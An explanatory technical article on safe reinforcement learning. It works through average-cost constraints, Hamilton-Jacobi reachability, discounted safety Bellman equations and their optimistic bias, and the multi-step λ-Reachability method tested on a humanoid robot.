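# Safe reinforcement learning with safety Bellman equations, adversarial training and fast recovery

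## Constraints, failure and the states from which failure can be avoided

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot's control program learns by trial and error which actions earn it the most reward. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements the agent must meet while pursuing that reward, such as keeping a car from hitting anything or a chemical reactor from overheating. Much of the field keeps a separate running total of penalties for unsafe behavior and tries to hold it low on average. Another line of work, which grew out of control theory, has the agent learn to predict how bad the worst single moment ahead will be. Its basic tool is the safety Bellman equation, which passes this prediction backward from later states to earlier ones. Researchers have combined it with training against an adversary that tries to cause failures, and with objectives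 that bring an agent back quickly after it has left the safe region.

### Rewards, values and the Bellman equation

A *state* s describes everything about a situation that matters for what happens next. For a car on a straight road, position and speed are enough. At each step the agent picks an *action* a, the environment moves to a next state s′, perhaps with some randomness, and the agent receives a number, the *reward* r. This setup is a Markov decision process. A *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and the usual goal, as Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, formulate it, is a policy that maximises the expected value of

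r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The *discount factor* γ is a number a little below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

The *value* of a state, written V_r(s) here, is the discounted sum that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy. Values at neighbouring moments have to agree with each other, and the Bellman equation expresses that agreement:

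V_r(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γ · E[V_r(s′)]

The E stands for an average over the possible next states. If a step earns a reward of 1 and leads to a state worth 10, then with γ = 0.9 the state before it is worth 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10. Learning algorithms turn the equation into an update, or *backup*, in which the agent takes a step, computes the right-hand side from its current estimates, and moves its estimate for s toward the result. Because of the discount factor, a full round of exact backups is a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two sets of estimates closer together by a factor of γ, so repeated rounds converge to a single answer from any starting guess.

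### What a cap on average cost allows

The standard way to add safety is the constrained Markov decision process, or CMDP. Each step now carries a cost c as well as a reward, for instance 1 whenever a robot touches a hazard. The agent maximises expected reward subject to

E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d

where d is a budget that the designer sets. Many algorithms enforce the budget with a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight on cost that goes up while the average cost exceeds d and comes down once it drops below.

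Suppose the budget is 25 per episode, ignore discounting, and compare the total costs of two policies over ten episodes:

- Policy A: 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10, 10
- Policy B: 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 100

Both patterns average 10, so both satisfy the constraint. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, use the second as their example of a compliant policy that exceeds its budget fourfold in one episode out of ten. The multiplier cannot correct this because it receives only the average, which is the same for both patterns.

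An optimal policy can also look like B. *Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) describes a tiny decision problem in which going left earns one unit of reward and does one unit of damage, while going right does neither. If expected damage may not exceed c, the optimal policy goes left with probability c/(1+c) each time. For c = 5, that policy does no damage in one episode out of six, and twenty units or more in about one out of forty. An optimal policy under a hard limit of 5 earns the same average reward but does exactly five units of damage in every episode.

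The same averaging happens within a single episode. An episode with a cost of 1 at each of ten steps has the same undiscounted total as one with nine steps of zero cost and a final step with a cost of 10, even if only the second includes a crash. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a car that must keep its distance from other road users at every moment, since a good average distance does not prevent a collision at a single time step.

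Tetteh and Fleming trained five standard CMDP algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a cost budget of 25. The average cost of the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times that budget. Most of those policies also exceeded the budget on mean cost, so their results reflect weak optimisation as much as a weak criterion. However, one algorithm met the constraint with a mean cost of 19, while its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139. On simulated running tasks, where the cost counted steps above a speed limit, several methods did keep the worst tenth within budget. No method they tried did so on the navigation task they studied most closely, including one guided by a learned estimate of the worst future violation, so using the worst moment instead of the average is evidently not enough by itself.

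Constraining the average cost also has a mathematical advantage. Expected total cost is linear in how often a policy visits each combination of state and action, so under mild conditions the multiplier method can in principle find the true constrained optimum. Mukhopadhyay, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) prove in *Robust Peak-cost Constrained Reinforcement Learning* that this property can fail when the constraint is on the highest cost along the trajectory, even in a problem with two states.

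### The car that has not crashed yet

Methods based on the worst moment start from a *safety margin* g(s), a number for each state that is negative exactly when the state counts as a failure. For a car heading toward a wall, g can be the distance to the wall in metres, negative beyond the wall. The states with a negative margin form the *failure set*.

A car travelling at 10 m/s that can brake at 5 m/s² needs v²/(2 × 5) = 100/10 = 10 m to stop. If it is 8 m from the wall, its margin is +8 and it has not yet failed, but no action can prevent a collision. Under full braking it hits the wall after about 1.1 seconds, still moving at 4.5 m/s, and a cost that counts collisions stays at zero until then. To avoid the collision, the car had to start braking at least 10 m from the wall, a point it passed a fifth of a second ago if it was holding its speed. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) treats this as the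 fundamental problem of safety-critical control: actions that violate no constraint now can lead to states from which failure is unavoidable.

So "not a failure" is too weak a test. The *safe set* contains only those states from which some policy can avoid failure forever. Yu and colleagues call it the largest feasible set, and Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, use the older control-theory name, viability kernel. A single number per state identifies it. The *safety value* V(s) is the lowest margin that will ever occur from s if the agent acts to keep that minimum as high as possible:

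V(s) = max over policies of [ min over all future times t of g(s_t) ]

For a car at distance d from the wall and forward speed v, the best action is full braking, and the formula gives V = d − v²/10. At 8 m and 10 m/s, V is −2, which means the car is two metres short of the distance it needs to stop. At 8 m, any speed up to about 8.9 m/s is safe.

Papers use different sign conventions. Yu and colleagues, for example, count zero and below as safe. From here on, a margin of zero or more means that a state is not a failure, and a safety value of zero or more means that failure can be avoided. Results from papers that use the opposite convention are converted to this one.

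### The barrier condition

Knowing the safe set does not yet tell an agent how fast it may approach the edge. Control engineers often answer that with a *barrier condition*, a limit on how much a safety function h may fall in one step:

h(next) ≥ (1 − α) · h(now), with α between 0 and 1

If h is at least zero now, so is the right-hand side, and h therefore stays at least zero at the next step and, by repetition, at every later one. A small α makes the agent slow down early. In one step, an agent at h = 6 can drop no lower than 5.4 with α = 0.1, but can reach the boundary with α = 1.

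The guarantee depends on the choice of h, because it assumes that some available action always meets the condition. Suppose h is the raw distance to the wall, α = 0.2 and each step lasts a tenth of a second. At 8 m, the car may lose up to 1.6 m in the next step. At 10 m/s it loses 1 m, so it meets the condition without braking. The same is true at 7, 6 and 5 m. At 4 m it may lose only 0.8 m, but it loses 0.975 m even under full braking, so no available action meets the condition.

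With h = d − v²/10 this cannot happen. Full braking keeps h constant, because the remaining distance d and the stopping distance v²/10 shrink at the same rate. So from any state with h ≥ 0, at least one action satisfies the condition, and the car that can no longer stop in time already has h = −2. A barrier condition's usefulness depends on the function used in it, and the safety value is the natural candidate.

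### Computing the safe set, and what it costs

For the car, the safety value can be calculated with school physics. Most systems have no such formula, and *Hamilton-Jacobi reachability* is the classical method for computing the value numerically. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduces the method with two aircraft that must stay five miles apart. The failure set contains every arrangement in which they are closer than that. The method works backward from this set to find every arrangement that can still lead to a loss of separation despite the best possible control. Engineers call the result a backward reachable tube when it covers failure at any time within the horizon, and a backward reachable set when it covers failure only at the end. Every state outside the tube is safe for that horizon, and the calculation also gives the actions that keep the system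 safe. The full theory allows for disturbances, such as wind or the other pilot's actions, and assumes the worst case.

In continuous time the value solves a partial differential equation. A version in discrete steps shows the mechanism more plainly, here for a system without randomness:

1. Lay a grid over the state space and set V(s) = g(s) at every point.
2. At every point, look up the value of the state that each action leads to, and take the best one.
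3. Replace V(s) with that number or with g(s), whichever is lower.
4. Repeat until the values stop changing, or until the sweeps cover the horizon.

The third step is the undiscounted safety Bellman equation, V(s) = min{ g(s), max over actions of V(s′) }. Each sweep carries information about failure back one time step, so after k sweeps V(s) is the worst margin the agent must accept within the next k steps. With 0.1-second steps, the value for the car at 8 m stays positive for eleven sweeps. It turns negative in the twelfth, when the horizon is long enough for the car to reach the wall, and settles at −2 by the twentieth.

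The first step is the problem, because the table grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. With M grid points along each of n dimensions, it has Mⁿ entries, the count given in the running-time analysis of *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Hybrid Systems* (2026). At 101 points per dimension, a three-dimensional problem has 1,030,301 entries, which fit into 4 megabytes. A ten-dimensional problem at the same resolution has about 1.1 × 10²⁰ entries and would need some 440 million terabytes. Even a quadrotor has twelve dimensions, three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation.

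Faster hardware moves this limit very little. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, solve a three-dimensional pursuit problem in 9 milliseconds on a single workstation graphics card, fast enough to recompute the safe set while a robot is moving. In four dimensions, a coarse grid with 31 points per side takes 16 milliseconds, and one with 51 points takes 0.22 seconds, too slow for a control loop that runs thirty times a second. They put the limit of their approach at four dimensions and write that they "only move the constants". At the same speed per grid point, even the coarse grid would take more than five months in ten dimensions, if a machine existed with enough memory to hold it. Computing the set in advance allows slightly more dimensions. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning*,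 put the practical limit for grid methods at six.

This computational burden is why researchers turned to reinforcement learning. In *Bridging Hamilton-Jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019) noted that existing reachability tools were impractical beyond small problems, while learning methods had become good at approximating solutions to large ones. A neural network replaces the table, and the agent updates it at the states it visits instead of enumerating every state. The agent also needs no equations of motion, since it observes where each action leads. Ganai and colleagues list published results of this kind with 18 state dimensions for Fisac's group and 112, most of them lidar readings, for Yu and colleagues.

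The accuracy of a network trained on samples is hard to check. The error on a grid shrinks as the cells get smaller, but a network can be badly wrong in states the agent seldom visits. The convergence argument for ordinary value learning also depends on the discount factor, and the update in the third step above has none, so Fisac and colleagues first had to find a discounted form of it that is a contraction.

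## The discounted safety Bellman equation

The undiscounted safety Bellman equation comes from splitting one minimum into two parts. Let s′ be the state that action a leads to, and leave randomness aside for now. The lowest margin from s onward is either the margin now or the lowest margin from s′ onward, whichever is smaller:

V(s) = max over policies of [ min{ g(s), lowest margin from s′ onward } ]

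The agent is already in s, so nothing it does can change g(s). Its choices affect only the other term, which is largest if it picks the action whose next state has the highest safety value and continues optimally from there. The maximum can therefore move inside:

V(s) = min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

The true safety value satisfies this equation, but so do many wrong answers.

### False solutions

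A car parked 8 m from the wall with its engine off stays in the same state, so the undiscounted safety Bellman equation becomes V = min{8, V}. The true value, 8, satisfies this equation, but so does every smaller number, including 3, 0 and −100.

The same thing can happen across the whole state space. If V equals a constant c everywhere, and c is below every margin, then min{g(s), c} = c and the backup changes nothing. *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets* (Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) uses this to show that the backup is not a contraction. The paper clips all margins to lie between −L and L, so every constant below −L is a solution. With L = 5, estimates of −10 everywhere and −20 everywhere stay 10 apart after any number of backups.

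The grid method avoids the problem by starting from V = g, so its estimates begin at or above the true values and come down to them. With a neural network, approximation errors would soon push some estimates too low, even if the first outputs matched g. If the estimates for every state in a loop are too low, the backup cannot raise them.

### Discounting from a ceiling

Akametalu and colleagues rejected the obvious fix, which is to multiply the margin t steps ahead by γᵗ before taking the minimum. Discounting should make distant moments matter less, but shrinking a positive margin makes it more likely to be the minimum. For the parked car, 8γᵗ approaches zero as t grows, so the value is 0 instead of 8.

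Their solution is to measure margins downward from a ceiling L that no margin exceeds. The difference g − L is never positive, so shrinking it moves it up toward zero and makes it less likely to be the minimum. Without the opposing player that they also allow for, the discounted value is

Z(s) = L + max over policies of [ min over t of γᵗ(g(s_t) − L) ]

and its backup is

Z(s) = min{ g(s), (1 − γ)L + γ · max over a of Z(s′) }

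The estimates on the right-hand side now carry a factor of γ, which makes the backup a contraction.

This was tested on a double integrator, a point whose acceleration the controller sets. The task was to keep its position between 0 and 4 and its speed at 3 or less. On a grid of 161 by 161 points, the discounted backup gave answers that differed by at most 0.0003 when started from its usual values and from all zeros. The undiscounted backup failed to converge from zeros.

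Because the computation can start anywhere, an engineer can also reuse an old solution after the system changes, though the time saved varies. In a three-dimensional pursuit game, reuse cut the computing time from 417 to 309 seconds after the evader became more agile, but only from 301 to 297 seconds after the pursuer did.

However, discounting pulls every future margin up toward the ceiling L, so Z is never lower than the true safety value and can be positive in a state where failure is unavoidable. Akametalu and colleagues show that if the smallest margin always occurs within T steps, Z is at most L(1 − γᵀ) in any such state. Raising the threshold from zero to this bound excludes every unsafe state, but also some safe ones. For the double integrator, they assumed that the smallest margin occurs within two seconds, which gives a threshold of 18% of L at a discount rate of 0.1 per second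 and 33% at 0.2.

### Discounting toward the present margin

In 2019 Fisac and colleagues, a group that included Akametalu's main coauthors, replaced the ceiling with the margin of the current state:

V(s) = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a of V(s′) }

Most later work builds on this discounted safety Bellman equation. *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo et al., 2021) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues. The episode ends now with probability 1 − γ, in which case the agent's worst margin from s is g(s). Otherwise, the ordinary safety backup applies. At γ = 0.99, an episode lasts 100 steps on average.

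Discounting removes the false solutions. If V equals a constant c below every margin, the right-hand side is (1 − γ)g(s) + γc, which is greater than c, so the backup raises the estimate. For the parked car with γ = 0.9, an estimate of −100 becomes −89.2, then −79.5, and eventually approaches 8.

To prove that this backup is a contraction, let V and W be any two estimates, and let D be the largest difference between them in any state.

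1. Apply the backup to both and subtract. The term (1 − γ)g(s) is the same in both results and cancels, which leaves γ times the difference between min{g(s), max V(s′)} and min{g(s), max W(s′)}.
2. Capping two numbers at the same ceiling cannot move them further apart. The difference between the two minimums is therefore no larger than the difference between max V(s′) and max W(s′).
3. Suppose max V(s′) is the larger of these, and action a* attains it. Since max W(s′) is at least as large as W at the state that a* leads to, the two maximums differ by no more than V and W differ at that one state. If max W(s′) is larger, the same argument works with the roles reversed.
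4. V and W differ by at most D at any state, including that one.

After the backup, the estimates differ by at most γD in every state. Repeated backups therefore converge to the same solution from any starting estimate. The guaranteed contraction factor is γ for both the 2018 and 2019 equations, although Ganai and colleagues credit the 2019 equation with faster convergence. If two estimates are constants below every margin, either backup multiplies the difference between them by exactly γ.

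### A doomed path that looks safe

The unique solution differs from the true safety value. For example, suppose an agent with no choice of action moves along a path of five states with margins 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, then stays in the last state forever. Failure is certain from the start, so the true safety value is −1 in all five states.

| State | Margin | True safety value | 2019 equation, γ = 0.9 | 2019 equation, γ = 0.99 | 2018 equation, γ = 0.9, L = 4 |
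|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.25 | −0.86 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | −0.17 | −0.91 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 2 | −1 | −0.52 | −0.95 | −0.05 |
| 4 | 1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.98 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

The values are computed backward from the last state. In state 4, the 2019 equation with γ = 0.9 gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−1) = −0.8, and in state 3 it gives 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.52. By state 1 the value is positive, which is a false-safe error.

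The continuation probability explains the 0.25. Starting from state 1, the episode ends at once with probability 0.1, and the worst margin is then 4. It ends in state 2 with probability 0.09, in state 3 with probability 0.081 and in state 4 with probability 0.073. Only the remaining 66% of episodes reach the failure. The average worst margin is 0.4 + 0.27 + 0.162 + 0.073 − 0.656 ≈ 0.25. The equation gives the right answer for an agent that has a one-in-ten chance of being taken out of danger at every step, which a real robot does not have.

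The same problem occurs with the car 8 m from the wall at 10 m/s. Its true safety value is −2, but with full braking and steps of 0.1 s, the 2019 equation gives about +2.8 at γ = 0.9 and −1.3 at γ = 0.99.

These errors are always overestimates. Applying the discounted backup to the true safety value V gives (1 − γ)g(s) + γV(s), which is at least V(s) because the present margin g(s) is never lower than the worst margin from now on. Further backups never lower the estimate, so the discounted value is at or above the true one in every state. With exact computation, a negative discounted value therefore proves that failure is unavoidable, but a positive one does not prove that the state is safe, which is the guarantee a safety method needs.

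The error can also make the policy choose the wrong action. Suppose an agent can enter either state 1 of the doomed path or a state where the margin stays at 0.1 forever. At γ = 0.9, the values of these options are 0.25 and 0.1, so the agent chooses the path that ends in failure.

Discounting can make the value positive despite a distant enough future failure, and the distance required depends on how negative the margin becomes. If the margin stays at 1 and then drops to −1 for good, the discounted value is positive when the drop is at least 7 steps away at γ = 0.9, 69 steps at γ = 0.99, and 693 steps at γ = 0.999.

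Some forms of discounting preserve the sign. In *Computing Sound Lower and Upper Bounds on Hamilton-Jacobi Reach-Avoid Value Functions*, Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025) multiply margins directly by γᵗ in problems that also have a target to reach, and point out that the result has the correct sign for any γ. Without a target, the same idea gives the backup V(s) = min{g(s), γ · max V(s′)}, the repair that Akametalu and colleagues rejected. On the doomed path with γ = 0.9, this backup gives −0.66, −0.73, −0.81, −0.9 and −1, all correctly negative.

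Under this equation, every safe state has a value of exactly zero, whether it is one metre from danger or fifty. A state 100 steps before a failure of depth 1 has a value of about −0.00003, which is too small to expect a neural network to distinguish it from zero. The equation gets the signs right in theory, which the 2018 and 2019 equations do not always do, but it loses their usable margin and leaves a network almost nothing to learn from.

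*Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) offers another alternative. It replaces the minimum with a running cost summed over time, constructed so that the total is negative exactly for states in the backward reachable tube. Hsu and colleagues show that if the task includes reaching a target, a similar discounted backup is conservative instead.

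### From the equation to a training target

To learn the safety value from experience, the agent needs an estimate for each action as well as each state. Q-learning stores Q(s, a), the value of taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterward. After each step, the agent computes a target from what it observed,

y = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) }

and moves Q(s, a) a fraction of the way toward y. Ordinary Q-learning has the target r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), so a programmer who wants to turn an existing implementation into a safety learner mainly has to replace that one line and supply a margin instead of a reward.

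Suppose the margin is 3 and the best estimate for the next state is −0.52. With γ = 0.9 the target is 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.52) = −0.17. If the old estimate was 1 and the learning rate is 0.1, the new estimate is 0.88. A single update therefore lowers the estimate only slightly, and it takes many such updates for a danger many steps ahead to be reflected in the current state's estimate.

Neural networks add another problem, because the max in the target tends to pick actions whose values the network overestimates. With a safety value, these actions look safer than they are. Hsu and colleagues' version uses two networks to reduce this error. The network in training selects the best next action, and a separate target network supplies that action's value.

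If actions are continuous, such as a steering angle or a motor torque, the agent cannot compare all of them. *Actor-critic* methods train one network, the actor, to choose actions and another, the critic, to evaluate them. The critic's target replaces the maximum over actions with the value of the action that the actor chooses:

y = (1 − γ) · g(s) + γ · min{ g(s), V(s′) }

The actor then shifts toward actions with higher critic values. The critic evaluates the current policy, not the best possible one. If a poor driver would crash from a given state, the critic correctly learns a negative value there, even though a better driver could have stopped. The critic's safe region approaches the full safe set only as the actor improves.

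Exact answers need γ close to 1, but learning is faster and more stable when γ is lower. Exact backups need at most 44 rounds to shrink an initial error by a factor of 100 at γ = 0.9, 459 at γ = 0.99 and about 4,600 at γ = 0.999. Akametalu and colleagues also quote a standard bound for contractions, under which estimates are within ε/(1 − γ) of the exact solution for that γ if one more backup would change them by at most ε. The bound is 10ε at γ = 0.9 and 100ε at γ = 0.99, so a network that fits its own targets equally well at both values may be ten times further from the exact solution at γ = 0.99.

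The usual compromise is to *anneal* γ, or raise it toward 1 during training. A low γ early on gives the network a rough estimate that emphasises nearby failures. After each increase, training starts from a solution already close to the new one. The contraction allows this because it converges from any starting point. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) used annealing as the main baseline for their work on humanoid robots in *λ-Reachability*, raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99. The final values still have the optimism of γ = 0.99. Chen and Li's team objects that γ controls both the stability of training and the accuracy of the result. Newer multi-step backups try to separate the two.

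### The 2019 experiments

Fisac and colleagues first checked the safe sets that Q-learning produced against analytic and numerical solutions, which exist only for small systems. They then moved to larger simulated systems, which according to Ganai and colleagues included a lunar lander and an 18-dimensional jumping half-cheetah, a two-legged robot that moves in a vertical plane. In these experiments, they used the learned safety value as the critic and trained the policy with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes actions more likely if they lead to good outcomes.

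On the small systems, comparing the learned safe set with an exact solution computed on a grid tested whether the set was correct. The half-cheetah is far too large for a grid, so there was no exact solution to compare with. A policy that avoids failure there shows that the training signal is useful, but not that the learned value has the right sign everywhere. The experiments also had no random or adversarial disturbances.

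### Random environments

The derivation at the start assumed that an action always leads to the same next state. If outcomes are random, the result depends on whether the agent averages before or after taking the minimum.

Suppose a robot has a margin of 2, and its only action leads with equal probability to a place where the margin stays at 10 or to a fall that leaves it at −4. A program that knows these probabilities might average the next values first, which gives 3, and then take min{2, 3} = 2. The result looks entirely safe because the good outcome has cancelled out the fall. Taking the minimum for each outcome first gives 2 and −4, which average to −1. Averaging first never gives a lower value than taking the minimum first, so it is another source of optimism.

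Q-learning does the better of these two calculations for a single step. Its target applies the minimum to each next state it observes, and the gradual updates do the averaging afterward. Over several steps, however, the minimum is applied to a next-state value that is already an average. If a state with a margin of 1 comes before the robot's current one, the earlier state's backup is min{1, −1} = −1. The worst margin from there is 1 half the time and −4 the other half, an average of −1.5. The random ending that γ introduces has the same effect whenever margins rise before they fall. On a path with margins 1, 3 and then −1 forever, the 2019 equation with γ = 0.9 gives −0.44, while the average worst margin at the random ending is −0.62.

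Even a correct average would be a poor test of safety. If the fall has a probability of 10% instead of 50%, the robot's average worst margin is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−4) = 1.4, which is comfortably positive. Ganai and colleagues accordingly consider the expected worst violation unsuitable for hard constraints, and describe a version that replaces the margin with a plain yes or no. Let φ(s) be 1 if s is a failure. Otherwise,

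φ(s) = min over a of E[φ(s′)]

This φ is the lowest achievable probability of ever failing. The order of operations no longer matters, because a state that has already failed has a value of 1 whatever follows, and any other state takes the average value of the states that follow it. For the robot with the even odds, φ is 0.5, as it is in the state before.

However, φ doesn't measure how near a miss was or how severe a failure would be. Its equation also needs discounting, because in a state where the robot can stay forever, the undiscounted equation reduces to φ = φ, which any number satisfies. Ganai and colleagues point out that the 2018 and 2019 equations become the same for a yes-or-no signal. Both then multiply the average by γ in every state that is not a failure, so a failure that is certain to happen in 100 steps appears as a probability of 0.37 when γ = 0.99.

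## Later safety backups that reduce bias and pass warnings back faster

Later work has tried to fix two faults in the discounted safety Bellman equation. The equation misplaces the boundary of the safe set because discounting makes distant failures count for less. It also passes information about a failure back only one step per backup. If a robot falls 50 steps after someone pushes it, the fall cannot affect the value at the push until about 50 backups later, and a neural network that moves only partway toward each target needs many more.

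One alternative is to wait until a recording ends and train each state on the lowest margin that followed it. A failure then affects the targets for all earlier states at once, and no discount is needed. But the agent cannot learn until the recording is complete, and the targets can vary widely between recordings. λ-Reachability, the multi-step method that Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, combines the two approaches.

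### A random look-ahead

λ-Reachability estimates the lowest margin that will occur if the agent keeps following a given policy. It is modelled on TD(λ), a standard way of mixing short and long look-aheads when learning ordinary reward values. For each state s_t in a recording, the algorithm computes a target in three steps:

1. Draw a random number of steps n. The count starts at 1 and continues to the next number with probability λ each time, so n = k has probability (1 − λ)λᵏ⁻¹ and the average is 1/(1 − λ).
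2. Find the lowest margin among the n recorded states from s_t to s_{t+n−1}.
3. With probability δⁿ, look up the network's current estimate for s_{t+n}, and use it as the target if it is lower than the margin from step 2. Otherwise, ignore the estimate and use that margin.

In one line, this is

V(s_t) = E[ min{ g(s_t), …, g(s_{t+n−1}), B } ]

where B equals V(s_{t+n}) with probability δⁿ and is otherwise a number above every margin, which drops out of the minimum.

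On the doomed path with margins 4, 3, 2, 1 and −1, a draw of n ≥ 5 from state 1 includes the failure, so the target is −1 whatever the network predicts. With λ = 0.99, this happens 96% of the time. One-step backups that start from V = g need four rounds to pass the −1 back to state 1. At λ = 0, n is always 1, and the average target is (1 − δ)g(s) + δ · min{g(s), V(s′)}, which is the 2019 equation with δ in place of γ.

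Longer segments also help in random environments, where one-step backups hide some bad outcomes by averaging too early. A multi-step target takes the minimum along each recorded path before averaging.

### Accuracy without a weaker contraction

The current estimate enters the target only with probability δⁿ. If two estimates differ by at most D in any state, their backups therefore differ by at most E[δⁿ] · D, where

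E[δⁿ] = δ(1 − λ) / (1 − λδ)

With λ = δ = 0.99, the paper's main settings, this factor is 0.50. Exact backups then shrink an initial error to 1% of its size in seven rounds, compared with 459 rounds for the 2019 equation at γ = 0.99.

The solution is still optimistic, because ignoring the estimate amounts to assuming that nothing worse happens after the segment ends, but the bias is much smaller. State 1 of the doomed path gets a value of −0.997, compared with −0.86 under the 2019 equation at γ = 0.99. If the margin stays at 1 and then drops to −1 for good, the value is wrongly positive when the drop is at least 167 steps away, compared with 69 steps under the 2019 equation.

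Raising λ improves both the accuracy and the contraction, unlike raising γ in the 2019 equation. At λ = 0.999, with δ still at 0.99, the value turns positive only when the drop is at least about 800 steps away, and the contraction factor falls to 0.09. Chen and colleagues prove that as λ approaches 1, the solution converges to the policy's true safety value for any δ below 1.

At λ = 0.999 the average look-ahead is 1,000 steps, so the recordings have to be at least that long. The algorithm limits n to 200 steps or the end of the recording, whichever comes first. The paper states that this introduces a bias but does not quantify it. The roles of the two parameters are also less separate than the theorem suggests, since lowering δ at any fixed λ makes the value more optimistic. In simulation on flat ground, lowering δ from 0.99 to 0.5 raised the rate of false-safe errors from 0.21% to 17.54%.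 Lowering the limit on n from 200 to 50 made almost no difference in the same setting.

### Experiments on a humanoid robot

The experiments used the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot whose simulated version has 37 degrees of freedom. Chen and colleagues first trained a walking policy and froze it. They then learned its safety value from recordings of 2,048 simulated robots, each running for 1,000 steps with random disturbances. In the flat-ground test, the margin is negative if the robot's base sinks below 0.2 m or its body tilts more than 45 degrees. A second test adds slopes, stairs and 187 height measurements, which bring the network's input to 310 numbers. In the third test, a 50-gram ball flies at the robot every three to five seconds, and a hit also counts as a failure.

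The table gives the false-safe rate, the share of pre-failure states that were judged safe. The baseline is the 2019 equation with annealed γ. The last column shows a network trained directly on the lowest margin in the rest of each recording. The paper treats this network as an ideal for comparison, because recordings made outside controlled tests rarely divide into neat episodes.

| Test | One-step baseline | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.99 | Full recordings |
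|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, flat ground | 49.31% | 47.42% | 31.91% | 0.21% | 0.09% |
| Simulation, rough ground | 59.68% | 60.17% | 45.45% | 6.49% | 2.71% |
| Simulation, ball | 60.47% | 59.63% | 48.02% | 6.12% | 2.05% |
| Hardware, flat ground | 45.21% | 31.80% | 18.77% | 20.31% | 19.92% |
| Hardware, ball | 72.20% | 53.99% | 48.35% | 30.54% | 23.21% |

On flat ground in simulation, λ-Reachability also gave 99.98% of the longest possible warning before a failure, compared with 22.05% for the baseline. All these figures assume that a robot still upright at the end of a recording would have stayed safe.

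In simulation, the λ = 0 version did about as badly as the baseline, so the longer look-ahead accounts for nearly all of the improvement. But training lasted only 2,000 gradient steps. The baseline's target network moved 5% of the way toward the trained network every ten gradient steps, so it needed about 200 to cover most of the distance. At that rate, information about a fall could propagate back only roughly ten time steps before training ended. The baseline's poor results therefore probably come much more from slow learning than from the bias of discounting, and longer training might narrow the gap.

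In the hardware tests, the team trained the value in simulation and applied it to recordings of a real G1 robot with 29 degrees of freedom being pushed or having balls thrown at it. The value did not control the robot. In the ball test, the false-safe rate fell from 72.20% to 30.54%. This drop is harder to attribute to the longer look-ahead, because λ-Reachability was trained with three loss terms that the baseline lacked, including a classification loss on the value's sign. If the λ = 0 version was trained with the same three terms, about 18 of the 42 percentage points come from something other than the longer look-ahead. The settings also list only one random seed for each method.

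Shorter look-aheads did slightly better in the flat-ground hardware test, where λ = 0.5 had the lowest false-safe rate and gave 84% of the possible warning time, against 81% for λ = 0.99. Chen and colleagues suggest that sensor noise is the cause, because on flat ground the value depends entirely on the robot's own noisy readings of its joints and body. A network trained with long look-aheads relies on the future unfolding as it did in simulation, while one trained with short look-aheads relies more on what is happening now. Long look-aheads still helped in the ball test because a ball's path is smooth and predictable, and motion-capture cameras tracked it. The difference on flat ground is small compared with the spread between recordings, so it is weak evidence for this explanation. Chen and colleagues advise matching the average look-ahead, 1/(1 − λ), to the usual time before a failure.

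λ-Reachability trains two value networks, both initialized to predict that every state is safe, and uses the more optimistic of their two safety estimates in each target. This keeps false alarms from spreading backward through the minimum, but it makes missed dangers more likely.

λ-Reachability evaluates a policy and does not learn a better one, so a negative value means only that this particular walking controller will fail. Chen and colleagues propose using the method as the critic in actor-critic training, but they have not tested this. It would need care, because a multi-step segment shows what happened under the policy that made the recording, and a newer policy might have acted differently after the first step.

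### Shrinking the margin without changing its sign

λ-Reachability makes the error at the boundary smaller, but at any fixed λ below 1 some error remains. A way to avoid discounting altogether is to ask only about failures within a fixed number of steps. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) does this with a horizon that grows during training. Since the horizon is always finite, the backups don't need to be a contraction, and discounting becomes optional.

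For an unlimited horizon, El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, return to the idea of multiplying the margin itself by a discount, which preserves its sign. The value function comes from earlier work by Jason Choi and colleagues, who connected it to barrier conditions. The July 2026 paper adds a matching backup and a proof that it is a contraction. Written for avoiding failure, the backup is

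V(s) = max over a of min{ lowest discounted margin during the step, γ · V(s′) }

The first term covers the whole interval between two decisions. In the experiments, a step lasted 0.1 seconds and the algorithm checked the margin every 0.01 seconds, so it could detect a brief failure between decisions. If V is computed exactly, it is negative inside the backward reachable tube and nowhere else.

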